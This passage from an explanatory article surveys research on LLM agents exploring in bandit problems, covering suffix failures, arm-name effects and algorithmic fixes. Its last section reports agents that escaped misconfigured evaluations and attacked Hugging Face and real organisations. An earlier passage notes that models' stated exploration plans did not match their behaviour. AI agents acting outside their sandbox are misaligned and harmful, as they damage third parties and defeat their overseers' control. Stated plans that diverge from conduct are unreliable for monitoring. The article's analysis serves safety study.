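| Step-by-step reasoning only | 50% | 0.35 |
| Probabilities instead of one choice | 0% | 0.33 |
| Hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 0.68 |
| The same, with a reminder to reason | 0% | 0.47 |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.40 |
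| UCB | 2% | 0.55 |

After 100 steps, the basic prompt had earned more reward than UCB, even though half of its runs had stopped choosing the best button. That mistake takes more than 100 steps to show up in the reward, and by step 500 the basic prompt had clearly fallen behind.

Only the prompt with the reminder worked. In a longer test, with 40 runs of 200 steps, its suffix failure rate was 3%, compared with 12% for the same prompt with the raw history. When asked for probabilities, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures but kept pressing all the buttons about equally often. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that a useful summary is much harder to write when the best action depends on the situation, because each combination of action and situation may come up only a few times.

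If 60% of runs never recover, average regret grows by at least 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 per step, or about 120,000 over a million steps. The UCB1 bound for the same five buttons is about 2,200. An agent that explores like GPT-4 with the basic prompt therefore has no sublinear regret guarantee.

### Newer models

One possible explanation was that GPT-4 could not work out which button had the best record. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested this separately by showing models a finished history for five arms and asking which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made many mistakes, especially with long histories, while GPT-5-mini was always right.

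But a model that only reads its history, even perfectly, is following the greedy rule, which had suffix failures in about half of its runs in the 2024 tests. To avoid these failures, the model also has to try arms that look worse.

GPT-5 often stops exploring early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly pass arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. They ran 30 trials of 50 rounds each with GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small Qwen model. All three models tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds and use it almost every time, and in many trials it was the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two. Fifty rounds are too few to distinguish 60% accuracy from 50% with much confidence, so favouring the worse agent is understandable, but the models should have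 kept testing the other one.

The small Qwen model sometimes stayed with the worse agent even when the success rates were 10% and 50%. Other small models have also done badly. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B for 500 steps with the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, set to zero. The model had suffix failures in 90% of 20 runs and a regret of 90, compared with 1.1% and 17.6 for UCB. These figures are consistent with two runs choosing the best arm throughout and the other 18 never choosing it.

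As the number of arms grows, a model may leave most of them untried. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that, when given ten arms, Gemma 2 models that did not reason in writing tried only about a quarter of them. These models also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in the prompt, even when its reward was low. This could make a poor choice persist, because each repetition adds another example of it to the prompt. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) also found that models often commit early to a worse arm unless the prompt tells them to explore.

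Real repair work is harder than these tests because the best method depends on the build. Harris and Slivkins tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on a task where the best action depended on a described situation. Both models chose worse than a simple linear regression, which was right about 70% of the time.

### Names and signs

Language models read the names of the arms, which bandit algorithms ignore. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested three models on problems with three arms that gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In some runs the names were random strings. In others they suggested which arm was best, either correctly or with the names of the best and worst arms swapped.

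The next table gives regret in a clothing recommendation task, where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. The rewards had no noise, so trying each arm once would have revealed the best one.

| Model | Random names | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks | Swapped descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
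| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the worst arm was called "Highest", OLMo chose it on nearly every step of all ten runs. A bandit algorithm's bad runs, by contrast, result from unlucky early rewards and affect only a few independent copies. If a misleading name causes the mistake, every copy of the agent is likely to make it.

The models also explored much more, and relied less on the names, when Austin and colleagues made every reward negative by subtracting 100, so that the arms returned −25, −50 and −75. This change makes no difference to UCB1. A company that scores its agent by losses may therefore find that it experiments more than one scored by benefits, even if the two scores rank the methods identically.

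### Giving the model an algorithm

One remedy is to let an algorithm do the exploring. Choi and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with the small Qwen model, which chose between two agents that were right 60% and 40% of the time. They counted a run as stuck if the model chose the worse agent in most of the last ten rounds.

| Who chooses | Runs stuck on the worse agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|
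| Model alone | 50% | 20.0 |
| Model with the UCB formula in its prompt | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| Model with UCB scores from a calculator | 0% | 9.9 |
| UCB1 alone | 0% | 9.8 |

The model could follow the scores but could not reliably compute them. In this case, UCB1 did equally well without the model.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested models that choose which molecular designs to try next. The reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, yet they explored less than every policy based on a predictive model. Someone monitoring an agent therefore cannot tell from its stated plans whether it is exploring enough. Agents with access to UCB and a similar method also did worse than those tools alone, so even a correct tool may not be enough in harder tasks.

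In another approach, the language model carries out the steps of an algorithm itself. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) did this with posterior sampling, the idea behind Thompson sampling. How well the agent explored depended heavily on the temperature of the model that drew the samples. The paper cautions that 20 trials are too few to rank the methods.

Gurjar and colleagues let the model choose but change how it does so. They ask it for a list of candidate actions and score each one by the probability the model assigns to its wording. They then draw an action at random, almost evenly at first and later increasingly favoring high scores. With Llama 3.1 8B, this eliminated suffix failures and reduced regret from 90 to 28.7. Raising the temperature to 1.5 also eliminated suffix failures but left regret at 34.6.

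Training can lower average regret while making lasting failures more common. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandit problems with reinforcement learning. The trained models had lower regret than the original model over 300 steps but more suffix failures, because they stopped exploring sooner. Fan and Glynn similarly found that tuning bandit algorithms for the lowest expected regret makes very bad runs more likely.

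Language models may be more useful for deciding what to test. Harris and Slivkins asked the models to suggest a few candidates from a huge set, such as possible titles for a research paper, and gave the list to an ordinary bandit algorithm. This worked much better than baselines without a language model. A company that divided the work this way could also check the list for dangerous repairs before the algorithm tried any.

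### Fewer dangerous trials, but lasting habits

An agent that explores too little can cause fewer failures at first. Suppose the company has its earlier two methods, with outage rates of 1% and 2%, and adds a third that causes outages on 50% of builds. By the Lai-Robbins estimate, a good bandit algorithm uses the new method about nine times in a million builds, which causes about four outages. An agent that never tries the new method avoids those outages.

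However, if the agent settles on the 2% method, it causes about 10,000 more outages over the million builds than with the 1% method. Over 100 builds, the same choice adds only about one outage, so a short trial would probably not reveal the problem. If half of the company's copies settle on the 2% method, the average across all copies is about 5,000 extra outages per copy. The algorithm averages about 40, mostly from its trials of the 2% method.

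Too little exploration does not reliably protect against catastrophes either. An agent that explores little can still overwrite the customer database if it picks the wrong method once. Before it has any results, its choice depends on what the model already associates with each option, including the option's name, so it might first try a dangerous script called "safe cleanup".

### Learning from live use

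A company can also attach a bandit algorithm to a language model permanently, so that the agent keeps learning as it works. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, do this for agents that choose among software tools. The language model itself does not change. Just before each choice, the system reads the model's internal state, a long list of numbers u that represents the task and the work so far. It then computes a score for each tool a:

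score of tool a = θ_a · u + α √(uᵀ A_a⁻¹ u)

Here θ_a holds the learned weights for the tool, A_a summarises the situations in which the agent has used it, and α sets how much the agent explores. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large when the current situation differs from those in which the agent has used the tool. The agent uses the tool with the highest score and updates only that tool's values.

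Yu and colleagues tested this on four sets of tool-use tasks, which they gave the agent one after another in random order. They measured F1, which is high only if the agent picks most of the right tools and few wrong ones. With a small Qwen model, F1 rose from 0.520 to 0.585 on one set and from 0.272 to 0.366 on another. Across the four sets and two models, the method came first in seven of eight comparisons.

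These tests simulate live use but leave out two of its difficulties. After every step, the agent learned whether the tool it chose was on a list of correct answers, but a company using the agent would not have such a list. In a separate simulation, an agent that received feedback only at the end of each task found the best action 36% of the time, compared with 98% with feedback at every step. The tests also score every wrong tool as zero, whether it would have run a needless search or deleted a table, so neither F1 nor regret distinguishes costly failures from harmless ones.

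The bandit tests by Krishnamurthy, Choi and Gurjar have the same limitation, because every unsuccessful choice loses the same one point. Suffix failures and stuck runs come closest to a failure count, but they count bad runs rather than individual bad outcomes. To measure costly failures, researchers would have to give some actions a rare, large loss and report how often it occurred and at which step.

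When many people use the same agent, they may explore too little on their own. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models users who each make a few decisions, see everyone's past results and care only about their own outcomes. For example, an engineer with five builds to repair might test a doubtful method on the first, because a good result would help with the other four. But after enough unlucky results, the method's record is so poor that five builds are too few to justify another test. The next engineer sees the same record and makes the same choice, so nobody tries the method again, even if it is the best one.

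Banihashem and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of decisions per user, this happens with positive probability and makes expected regret grow linearly. The result holds even if users care only about their worst outcome. The proof assumes two methods, results of 0 or 1, and users who calculate perfectly. The researchers propose that someone other than the users make sure exploration continues.

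### Real harm during testing and training

Testing an agent before deployment is harmless only if the test environment is sealed, and several environments in 2026 were not. OpenAI's August technical report found that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the same month that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack during a security evaluation. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as it later described in *Path to Astra*, and announced a wider pause in September. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments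 for several weeks. None of these agents was running a bandit algorithm, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often such a learner would fail, but they do mean that a company cannot assume exploration before deployment is harmless.
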